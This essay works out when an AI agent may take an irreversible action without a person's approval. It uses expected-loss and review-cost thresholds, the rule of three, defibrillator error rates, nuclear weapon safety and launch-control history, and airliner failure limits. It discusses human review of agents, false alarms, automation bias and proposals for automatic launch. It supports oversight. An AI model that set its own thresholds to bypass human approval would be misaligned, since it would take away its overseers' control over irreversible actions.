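# When AI agents may take irreversible actions: acceptable error rates and final human decisions

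## Acceptable error rates, irreversible actions and final human decisions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. People can undo or correct most of these actions, but some are irreversible, such as deleting a company's only copy of its customer records. Whoever runs the agent has to decide when it may take an irreversible action without asking a person first.

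Engineers, doctors and military planners faced the same problem decades before AI agents existed. In some fields they settled on an acceptable error rate, meaning the share of actions that go wrong, or the number that go wrong per hour, mile or launch. In others they kept the final decision for a human, regardless of the machine's record.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be nearly as bad as the harm itself. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. If someone deletes a file that is also in last night's backup, restoring it takes an hour. If they delete the backup too, someone has to recreate the contents, if that is possible. A missile launch is at the far end of the scale. The degree depends on the surroundings as much as on the action, since the same delete command may be harmless on one server and ruinous on another, so a list of dangerous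 commands is only a rough guide.

Humans and machines commonly divide the work in three ways. Under a final human decision, a person must approve each particular action before it happens, as when a coding agent shows its user a command and waits for a yes. Under human supervision, the machine acts unless a person watching stops it. Under an advance rule, people approve a rule beforehand and a machine applies it without further approval. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* describes a medical example, a bedside device that can shock a patient's heart by itself after a physician has decided in which circumstances and how it should react. Humans make a decision in all three arrangements, but at different times and with different knowledge of the case.

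### Two thresholds

Suppose an action brings a gain B when it is right and a loss L when it is wrong, and that it is wrong with probability p. Doing nothing brings zero. On average the action is then worth (1 − p)B − pL, which is above zero when

p < B / (B + L).

If the gain and loss are equal, any error rate below 50% is acceptable. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the error rate has to be below 1 in 1,000. When the loss is much larger than the gain, the threshold is close to the gain divided by the loss (B/L), so a loss ten times larger lowers the threshold about tenfold.

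This gives the point at which an unreviewed action beats doing nothing. Whether to ask a human is a separate calculation. Let a review cost c, mostly the reviewer's time, and let h be the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. Without review the expected loss is pL. The review prevents a share h of it, so asking pays when phL is larger than c, or

p > c / (hL).

The machine may as well take a given action without asking when its error rate for that action is below c/(hL), the delegation threshold. If a review costs $2, a wrong action loses $100,000 and the reviewer catches half of the wrong actions, the threshold is 2/50,000, or 4 in 100,000. At that error rate, a million actions without review produce 40 losses, or $4 million. Reviewing all of them costs $2 million and prevents $2 million in losses, so the two policies cost the same.

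The calculation ignores wrongful refusals. If the reviewer refuses a share f of harmless actions, the gain B from each of those actions is lost, and the threshold becomes (c + fB)/(hL + fB). If a harmless action is worth $100 and the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, the threshold rises from 4 to 14 in 100,000.

With the same $100 gain, and again ignoring wrongful refusals, the two formulas together imply that the agent should act alone when its error rate is below 4 in 100,000. Between that rate and about 2 in 1,000, the action is worthwhile with a reviewer. Without one, it would stop being worthwhile at about 1 in 1,000, but the reviewer raises that limit by removing half the losses. Above about 2 in 1,000, nobody should attempt the action.

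The delegation threshold depends heavily on the catch rate h, which people usually guess. If the true catch rate is 5% instead of 50%, the threshold goes up tenfold, to 4 in 10,000. It rises because asking a worse reviewer prevents fewer errors, not because the agent has become safer, so the right response may be to find a better reviewer or to drop the action. The catch rate is also unlikely to stay fixed. At an error rate of 4 in 100,000, a reviewer sees one wrong request in 25,000 and will probably have stopped reading closely long before it arrives. Measured catch rates, which a later section reports for people who review a coding agent, are therefore more useful than any assumed value.

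### Why irreversibility changes the sum

Both formulas compare acting now with never acting, so they leave out the value of waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes this value for a tract of wild land that could be developed. Nobody knows yet how much later generations will value the land in its wild state, but people may learn more with time. An owner who waits can still build next year, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. The paper shows that an owner who allows for future learning should be more reluctant to build than one who only compares the average outcomes expected today. Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The result holds even for an owner who has no aversion to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

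The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a database that looks abandoned. Deletion would save $1,000 in storage, but there is a 0.5% chance that somebody still needs the data, in which case deletion would lose $100,000. The first threshold is 1,000/101,000, or about 1%, so the risk is low enough to allow deletion, which is worth $495 more on average than keeping the database. Now suppose the agent can first disconnect the database for a month, at a cost of $50, and that anyone who needs it will complain during that time. The agent then deletes the database only if nobody complains. This plan is worth $945 on average, $450 more than deleting at once.

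Economists use "option value" for two different amounts in such a case. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) defines them exactly: quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net advantage of waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment made the latter popular, and Fisher (1997) then examined how the two are related in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In the database case, the quasi-option value is $500 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is $450, because the month's storage costs $50. The net figure is the useful one for a decision about an agent because it includes the cost of delay, which is sometimes greater than the value of anything one could learn.

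The formulas also assume that losses average out. That is reasonable for a bank that makes a million payments and can treat fraud as a running cost, but a firm that loses its only database may not survive to earn the money back. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the firm, its chance of surviving 10,000 such actions is about 37%, however high the average profit. One could try to include the value of the firm's whole future in L, but nobody has estimated that value. The alternative is to cap the error rate directly, as aviation regulators did when they set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

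### Showing that an error rate is low enough

An error threshold is of little use unless someone can show that the agent meets it, and often the only evidence is a run of trials without an error. If the error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the error rate were any higher, n trials would all be free of errors less than 5% of the time.

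Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a particular procedure. They credit the formula to Hanley and state it for n above 30.

For the threshold of 4 in 100,000, the rule requires 75,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the tester then needs nearly 119,000 trials. The trials also have to resemble later use. Strictly speaking, the tester has to restart the count for each new version of the software. Ordinary trials, however many, can't measure how often the software fails when an attacker picks the inputs.

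Statisticians object that the rule is pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined. Suppose a ten-step task runs 3,000 times without a failure. The rule gives each step's failure rate an upper bound of 0.1%, and the ten bounds add up to 1%. Applying the rule to the task as a whole gives a bound of 0.1% from the same record.

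*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly that a cautious upper bound can lead to worse decisions when it is used in a later analysis, and that it is better to be candid and use everything one knows. The paper also warns that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting decisions. In the example above, after 20,000 clean trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 errors in 100,000. A Bayesian who began by treating all error rates as equally likely would now expect 5 in 100,000, while one who began with the Jeffreys prior, also a standard "neutral" choice, would expect 2.5. If the threshold for delegation is 4 in 100,000, the first Bayesian keeps asking a human and the second does not. The rule of three is crude but still has advantages for irreversible actions. Its errors mostly lead to unnecessary $2 reviews, and a company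 that wants its product approved cannot improve the result by choosing a convenient prior.

### The defibrillator and its two kinds of error

So far, "error" has meant a wrong action. A machine that can also do harm by failing to act needs two numbers, one for each kind of error. The automated external defibrillator, which treats cardiac arrest, has had both since 1997. In ventricular fibrillation, the main chambers of the heart quiver and pump no blood, and an electric shock may restore a working rhythm. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) for the Powerheart range of defibrillators reports that survival falls by 7% to 10% with each minute of delay. Other rhythms do not call for a shock, and shocking a heart that is still pumping can stop it. The device reads the heart's electrical signal through two pads and classifies the rhythm as one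 that calls for a shock or one that does not.

An automated defibrillator's miss rate is the share of shockable heart rhythms that it fails to detect, and its false alarm rate is the share of non-shockable rhythms that it would shock. Doctors usually quote the complements, sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate). The same terms apply to a human or automatic reviewer who checks an AI agent's actions: the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that the reviewer stops. However, a defibrillator's irreversible act results from a false alarm, while an agent's results from a miss by the reviewer.

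A defibrillator can be designed to miss fewer rhythms that need a shock, but it will then also shock more patients who should not get one. The manufacturer Philips (2017) scores each stretch of signal on heart rate, wave shape and regularity, and uses a boundary in those scores to separate rhythms to shock from the rest. The company set the boundary to shock fibrillation readily and ventricular tachycardia less readily, because tachycardia is a fast rhythm that sometimes still produces a pulse.

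The American Heart Association set minimum performance goals for both errors in 1997. The following table lists these goals alongside the Powerheart algorithm's field results from rescues between 1999 and 2016, taken from the FDA's file.

| Rhythm | Correct response | Recordings required | Minimum correct | Lower confidence limit required | Powerheart in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | 200 | over 90% | over 87% | over 93% of 1,035 |
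| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | 50 | over 75% | over 67% | over 97% of 58 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | 100 | over 99% | over 97% | 100% of 428 |
| Flat line (asystole) | No shock | 100 | over 95% | over 92% | over 99% of 1,969 |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | 30 | over 95% | over 88% | over 96% of 965 |

Philips adds that the association wants at least 300 non-shockable recordings, so a manufacturer can pass with about 550 recordings overall, a small number for a machine that may stop a heart. A hundred normal recordings without an error cannot show that the false alarm rate is below 1%. At the standard's 90% confidence level, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 2.3, and 100 error-free recordings support a specificity of about 97.7%, which fits the required limit of 97%. Claiming 99% specificity with 95% confidence takes 300 error-free recordings. Philips tested 300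 normal rhythms and reports no wrong decisions.

The standard allows a 10% miss rate for coarse fibrillation but only a 1% false alarm rate for a normal rhythm. It is not obvious that the limit on false alarms should be the stricter one. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* defends it by arguing that no patient should receive a shock because of a machine's wrong diagnosis. But the FDA's file lists possible harms in decreasing order of seriousness and puts failure to identify a shockable rhythm first and a wrong shock that induces cardiac arrest seventh. For an individual patient, the FDA's order seems right, since untreated fibrillation is fatal. The best argument for the standard is probably that the device analyses the rhythm again after a miss, so the error can still be partly corrected, whereas a shock cannot be undone.

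A device with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong in a much larger share of its decisions to shock. In an early hospital trial in the FDA's file, 117 patients wore a Powerheart for a total of 1,139 hours. The device identified all 92 shockable episodes and raised 6 false alarms in 1,071 non-shockable ones, a false alarm rate of 0.6%. But it decided to shock only 98 times, so 6% of those decisions were wrong. This gap widens as the condition gets rarer, and it should be very wide for a reviewer who looks for one dangerous action among thousands of harmless ones.

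Automated defibrillators perform worse in the field than on collections of recordings. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) reviewed three years of cardiac arrests. According to the summary in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, the devices carried by Boston's emergency crews reached a specificity of 99.9% but a sensitivity of only 81.0%. That sensitivity figure includes fine, low-amplitude fibrillation, for which the 1997 goals set no minimum. Operators accounted for slightly more than half of the 132 errors in 3,448 episodes. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a wrong shock to a 47-year-old man, whose device mistook a disturbance of the heart's upper chambers for ventricular fibrillation. The device's cut-off for signal strength was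 lower than that of other models.

The association did not change these goals when it updated its defibrillation guidelines in 2005, according to the trade publisher HMP Global Learning Network, and *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) still used them as its benchmark. The device it tested, from a manufacturer that employs some of the team, analyses the rhythm during chest compressions, which distort the signal. In 285 Paris patients, this first analysis wrongly flagged 72 of 535 flat-line readings as shockable. Before giving an irreversible shock, the device prompted rescuers to make a brief, reversible pause, typically of 10 seconds, so that it could analyse a clean signal. This second analysis rejected all 72 readings without any human judging the rhythm. The two-step sequence also missed slightly more cases of fibrillation, with sensitivity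 falling from 92.9% to 91.4%.

Many defibrillators require a person to trigger the shock. Each Powerheart model comes in an automatic version, which delivers the shock itself, and a semi-automatic version, which charges and then waits for the rescuer to press a button. Pressing the button is technically a final human decision, but most people who press it have no way to judge the patient's heart rhythm. They can check that the patient is unconscious and that nobody is touching them.

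Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, compared semi-automatic and automatic defibrillators on a manikin with 236 first-year medical students in Aachen. Without instruction, students took an average of 77.5 seconds to deliver a shock with the semi-automatic device and 85.2 seconds with the automatic one; a programmed delay of 3 seconds explains part of the gap. The shock was delivered safely by 92.4% of the semi-automatic group and 95.8% of the automatic group, a difference of four students. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, three students in the automatic group gave no shock because they went looking for a button and switched the device off. Devices that do have a shock button can also be misused. Among 19 deaths that users reported to the Powerheart's maker between 2014 and 2016, the company traced five cases to rescuers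 who had pressed the button before it began to flash, so that no shock followed.

The Aachen scenario always called for a shock, so it could not show whether anyone would have overruled a wrong one. A layperson almost certainly would not, so h is close to zero for a misread rhythm. As h approaches zero, c/(hL) grows without limit, so no error rate of the algorithm would make it worth asking a bystander about the rhythm. If the button is justified, it is because it keeps people's hands off the patient, and the automatic version did no worse at that.

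## Nuclear weapons: a number for accidents, a person for the launch

A nuclear weapon must always work when its owner orders it to and must never go off otherwise. As with a defibrillator, preventing one kind of error can cause the other, because a lock that prevents an unwanted explosion may also stick when the order is genuine. If a weapon has three locks in a row and each fails to open once in 1,000 orders, about 3 weapons in 1,000 will be duds. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design US nuclear weapons, recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the US Army opposed an extra safety switch in missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason.

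A nuclear weapon may detonate by accident, for example in a burning aircraft, or people may launch it by mistake because they believe a false warning of attack. The US government set numerical limits for accidental detonations. It has published no limit for mistaken launches, and it leaves the decision to launch to a person.

### The 1968 criteria

In the early 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear material separate from the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Later designs sealed the material inside permanently, and military planners had to decide how much risk was acceptable. According to Weaver, a Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental explosions about as often as major earthquakes and similar disasters. The study recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for the less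 powerful atomic bombs. Another study's figures implied a one-in-five chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion every decade once crews loaded the weapons onto aircraft. Nobody seems to have presented these figures to the public. After accidents, the military assured people that a nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible".

By the late 1960s agencies were quoting probabilities that they could not compare. Some were for one weapon and others for the whole arsenal, some for a year and others for a lifetime, and some already included the chance that an accident would happen at all. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the matter with a standard that is still essentially in force. Until a weapon receives its pre-arm signal, an early step in deliberate use, the probability of a nuclear detonation must not exceed

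- one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash.

Walske also required weapons to be "one-point safe", meaning that the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million if the ordinary explosive around the nuclear material goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash.

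The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes a Sandia history that states the late-1960s standard differently, as an annual risk of at most one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. The two versions roughly agree. If 10,000 weapons each carry a risk of one in a billion over a ten-year life, the risk for the arsenal is one in a million per year. If one weapon a year is in an accident, that adds another one in a million. In 1966, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain. A year with a crash like that would exceed the annual figure even if every weapon met Walske's limit.

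### Arguing for a number that nobody can test

By the rule of three, showing that the risk of a nuclear detonation is below one in a million per accident would take 3 million accidents without a detonation, and showing that it is below one in a billion per weapon lifetime would take 3 billion lifetimes without one. Weaver counts over 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. Not all of them involved weapons capable of a nuclear detonation, but even if they had, 30 accidents without a detonation would only show that the risk per accident was below about 10%.

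Sandia's safety engineers came to the same conclusion around 1968 and began to study how components behave when they burn or break. They filled a room with burned circuit boards to show managers and visiting defense officials. Boards had melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers then proposed a design that would fail safely even in accidents nobody had foreseen.

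Metal barriers enclose the detonators and other critical parts to isolate them from stray electrical energy. The arming signal passes through a strong link, a mechanical switch that opens the way only for a specific complex pattern. Engineers choose a pattern that accidents are extremely unlikely to produce, and the weapon does not store it. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. Since a hot enough fire could destroy any barrier, the design also includes a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a much lower temperature than the barriers and strong links.

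Designers reach the required figures by nesting several such subsystems and multiplying their failure rates. Two subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents have a combined failure rate of one in a million, and three have a combined rate of one in a billion. By the rule of three, each subsystem then needs about 3,000 failure-free trials instead of 3 million.

Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. If a single cause defeats both in a share q of accidents, the combined failure rate is about q plus one in a million. So q has to be below one in a million, and showing that by testing alone would again take about 3 million trials. The weak link works well against this problem in a fire, because heat disables the weapon before it threatens the strong link. For other causes, the argument depends on how well the engineers understand what an accident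 can do.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate safety mechanisms can badly understate the risk, as an accident in 1961 shows. On January 24 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened, and its arming sequence began. *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who later reviewed the accident, found that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work in the air and that the break-up had disabled two others. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. If a designer had given each mechanism a failure rate of 1 in 32 and multiplied the four, the estimated chance of an explosion would have been about one in a million, but with only the switch still working, the chance in this accident would have been 1 in 32.

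Even the last switch was unreliable. Jones noted that bombers had flown with such switches in the wrong position because of short circuits or human error. The impact turned the second Goldsboro bomb's switch to "armed", the National Security Archive reports, but also wrecked the contacts the bomb needed to detonate.

The Goldsboro bombs predated the new design, so they are not evidence against it. But the government was slow to adopt it. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts reported that for some accident conditions they could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials decided that more studies were enough, because no weapon had yet detonated by accident. Only half the stockpile had the new design by 1990, according to Weaver. *Nuclear weapon safety*, an expert panel's report, found that most weapons then in the stockpile would need modification to meet the criteria. The Department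 of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) acknowledges that nobody had extensively tested weapons against combinations of accident conditions, such as a crash followed by a fire, where independence is most doubtful.

No US weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, partly because the US stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. It ended the practice in 1968, a day after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the ice. This removed a major source of accidents, whatever the risk that any one accident would cause a nuclear explosion.

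### Who may launch

The United States uses two main safeguards against an unauthorized nuclear launch. Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and two officers in a missile launch center must both check that an order is authentic and turn their keys together. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code from higher command. President Kennedy ordered these locks for US weapons in Europe in 1962. Neither safeguard tests whether the order is a mistake, and the US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement.

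Governments may have avoided an error rate for launch orders partly because such a figure would be politically impossible to defend, but errors are also harder to define for launch orders than for accidents. Any detonation in a crash is an error, so engineers can count them. A launch order is wrong if the attack is imaginary, but it may also be wrong if the attack is real, and no test can settle that. Hellman asks the broader question of how often deterrence as a whole could acceptably fail. He would accept 1 in 100 million per year, about the chance of an asteroid impact that causes human extinction. If the risk were 1% per year, a child born today would have about a 57% chance of experiencing a nuclear war within 85 years. Hellman argues that even an estimate off by a factor of ten would help show where the real risk lies between these two figures.

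### Three false alarms

The evidence for relying on people comes mostly from false alarms. On November 9, 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defense command. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that operators saw an unmistakable full-scale attack on command centers, bombers and missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo that William Odom, a White House aide, passed on (*NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, 1979). NORAD's display showed over 200 missiles coming from submarines. But the warning satellites, which were working normally, had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. Officers at other command posts, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the contradictions within a minute, and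 a conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes.

By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring because human judgment could override the computers. But NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

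*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructed the next serious alarm for the Senate. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. When asked, NORAD had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their aircraft's engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed missiles from submarines.

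The officers disbelieved the warning for three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the missile counts did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts received warnings of different attacks. A faulty 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment had caused the error. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts. Three days later the fault recurred while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and crews started their engines again.

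On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported the launch of one US missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which was new, but he put the odds of a false alarm at only about even when he made the decision. Ground radar could not yet have detected a missile below the horizon, so he had to decide before a second sensor could confirm or contradict the satellites. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. This account relies heavily on what Petrov and a former commander recalled years later.

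Nobody launched a weapon in any of the three cases, but three successes are weak evidence. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials. The exact formula behind it gives an upper limit of about 63% on the share of such alarms that people would accept as real, so the record is compatible with people being wrong more than half the time.

Hart and Goldwater's counts provide a larger sample. From January 1979 to June 1980, US officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, alongside 3,703 routine ones. Four alarms went to the next level, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the level that includes the president. With no launches in 147 evaluations, the upper limit on the chance of a mistaken launch is about 2% per evaluation, which would still allow about two a year at that pace. Most of these cases were also much easier to judge than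 the alarm of November 1979.

No real attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have the same perfect record. Hart and Goldwater saw this problem and asked whether the crews could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. In the terms used for defibrillators, the alarms provide some evidence about specificity but none about sensitivity.

The alarms also came at fairly favorable moments. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. He also thinks that officials who blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoid learning how the organization let one fault spread so far. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a later summary of testimony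 by Congress's audit office, NORAD had addressed the faults but false events continued.

### Promises to keep a human in control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defense act for 2025 made it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires positive human action.

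The promises differ in scope. The 2022 wording covers both the decision and the information a president acts on, whereas the 2024 Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision. The 2025 act protects the authentication and execution of orders but does not mention who or what assesses a warning. A state could let software judge whether an attack was under way, give the president the software's conclusion and still comply with the Biden–Xi statement.

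After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional operations. However, Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and being "involved" may mean less than deciding. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to cooperate in keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and neither government has explained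 how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Formal arms control weakened in the same year. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renounce one. Such a commitment would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to learn how a state assesses an attack, they would need access to some of its most secret software.

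### The case for automatic retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in a 2019 essay, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, that the president may soon have too little time to decide how to respond to an attack. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles shorten the time between detection and impact. An enemy who expects to destroy the US command before it can respond may be tempted to strike first. The essay proposed an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance, which would replace the final human decision.

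Officials may have only minutes to respond to a missile warning. After a false warning of a missile from a submarine off Oregon, Odom wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. But within weeks of the essay, General Jack Shanahan rejected the idea for nuclear command, even though he ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence center at the time and wanted more AI almost everywhere else in the military.

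The usual reply is that the United States need not act on a warning, because its missile submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate hours later. But the submarines would still need an order, and the attack might kill everyone able to give one. Better communications and a secure line of succession address that danger without automatic launch, although Lowther and McGiffin could fairly respond that nobody can test these measures under a real attack either.

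A better objection is about when the system acts. The Soviet system Perimeter, from which the essay took its title, could send launch orders if it had lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding, among other conditions. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic, with a few officers in a bunker to take the last step. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, defended it as a way to keep leaders from launching too early, because a leader who doubts a warning can wait if retaliation will follow anyway. That benefit is lost if the system responds to the warning itself, and a false alarm then starts a war. If automatic retaliation can be defended at all, the defense applies to a system that waits for nuclear explosions, which does little to save forces that an enemy can destroy on the ground.

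### When a person sees only the machine's warning

A president cannot see a missile launch directly. If everything the president knows about it comes from computers, the final human decision may amount to accepting their output. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the general tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

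During a false alarm one night, Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates them to June 1980. June seems likelier, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and a chip writing 2s over zeros could produce the figure 2,200.

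Brzezinski had only the processed number and believed it, while the duty officers, who could compare it with the sensors, did not believe it. This supports the objection for top leaders, but also shows that people can catch a machine's error when they have a separate source of information. Petrov had no second sensor and still caught the error because he knew something about how wars start that was not in the satellite data.

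A program could have applied the same tests. A rule that required both satellites and radar to confirm an attack would have rejected all three alarms. A rule that ignored attacks by fewer than ten missiles would have rejected the 1983 alarm but not the one in November 1979. But such rules are easy to write after the event, and the argument for having a person decide is that an alarm may occur that nobody has written a rule for.

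After June 1980 the Air Force told the duty officer at Strategic Air Command to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds under most conditions before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater recommended that one command judge whether an attack was under way and another be responsible for the response. Software that merged every sensor into a single estimate could undo both precautions, since a fault in it would affect everyone who relied on it, just as a B-52's break-up over Goldsboro disabled several safety mechanisms at once. A president's approval is a stronger safeguard if someone in the chain of command can still check the satellite and radar data separately and has time to object.

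## Airliners: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Airliner regulators require that a catastrophic failure condition occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, a limit as small as Walske's figure for weapons in storage. A failure condition is the effect of one or more faults on an aircraft and the people aboard, such as a loss of all engine power. It is catastrophic if it would kill at least two people, usually by destroying the aircraft. Airliners provide far more experience than crashes involving nuclear weapons do. They fly tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators can eventually learn from experience whether the method works, but a new design starts without that experience.

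### Where the billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recounts how British regulators reached it. In the 1960s they put the risk of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of such accidents. They concluded that severe accidents due to systems should stay below one per 10 million hours in the new aircraft. Checking that total meant adding up every hazard on board, which proved impractical. So they assumed that an airliner has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

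(1 per million hours × 10%) / 100 = 1 per billion hours.

*AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance, starts from the same two figures and also explains that nobody can tell whether a design meets the total until they have analyzed all its systems.

The regulators started from the risk passengers were already taking, rather than asking them what risk they would accept. This is a sounder basis than the comparison with earthquakes that military planners used for hydrogen bombs. But the figure of 100 catastrophic conditions is only a round assumption. A design with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk.

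Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Effect on pilots | Highest permitted frequency, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | Slightly more work | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few | Too much work to rely on them | about 1 in 10 million |
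| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacity | about 1 in 1 billion |

The permitted frequency falls a hundredfold at each step. Since an acceptable error rate falls roughly in proportion to the loss, this implies that each level is 100 times worse than the one before. European regulators had long used all four levels, but the FAA added "hazardous" to its rule only in August 2024, with *System Safety Assessments*.

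Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once. With 10,000 aircraft, the expected number of occurrences is about one. The FAA describes a failure this rare as one that nobody expects in the entire life of all aircraft of a type, so for a very large fleet the numerical limit is less strict than this description. The FAA gives priority to the description. A manufacturer who calculates a rate of one in a billion flight hours still falls short if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

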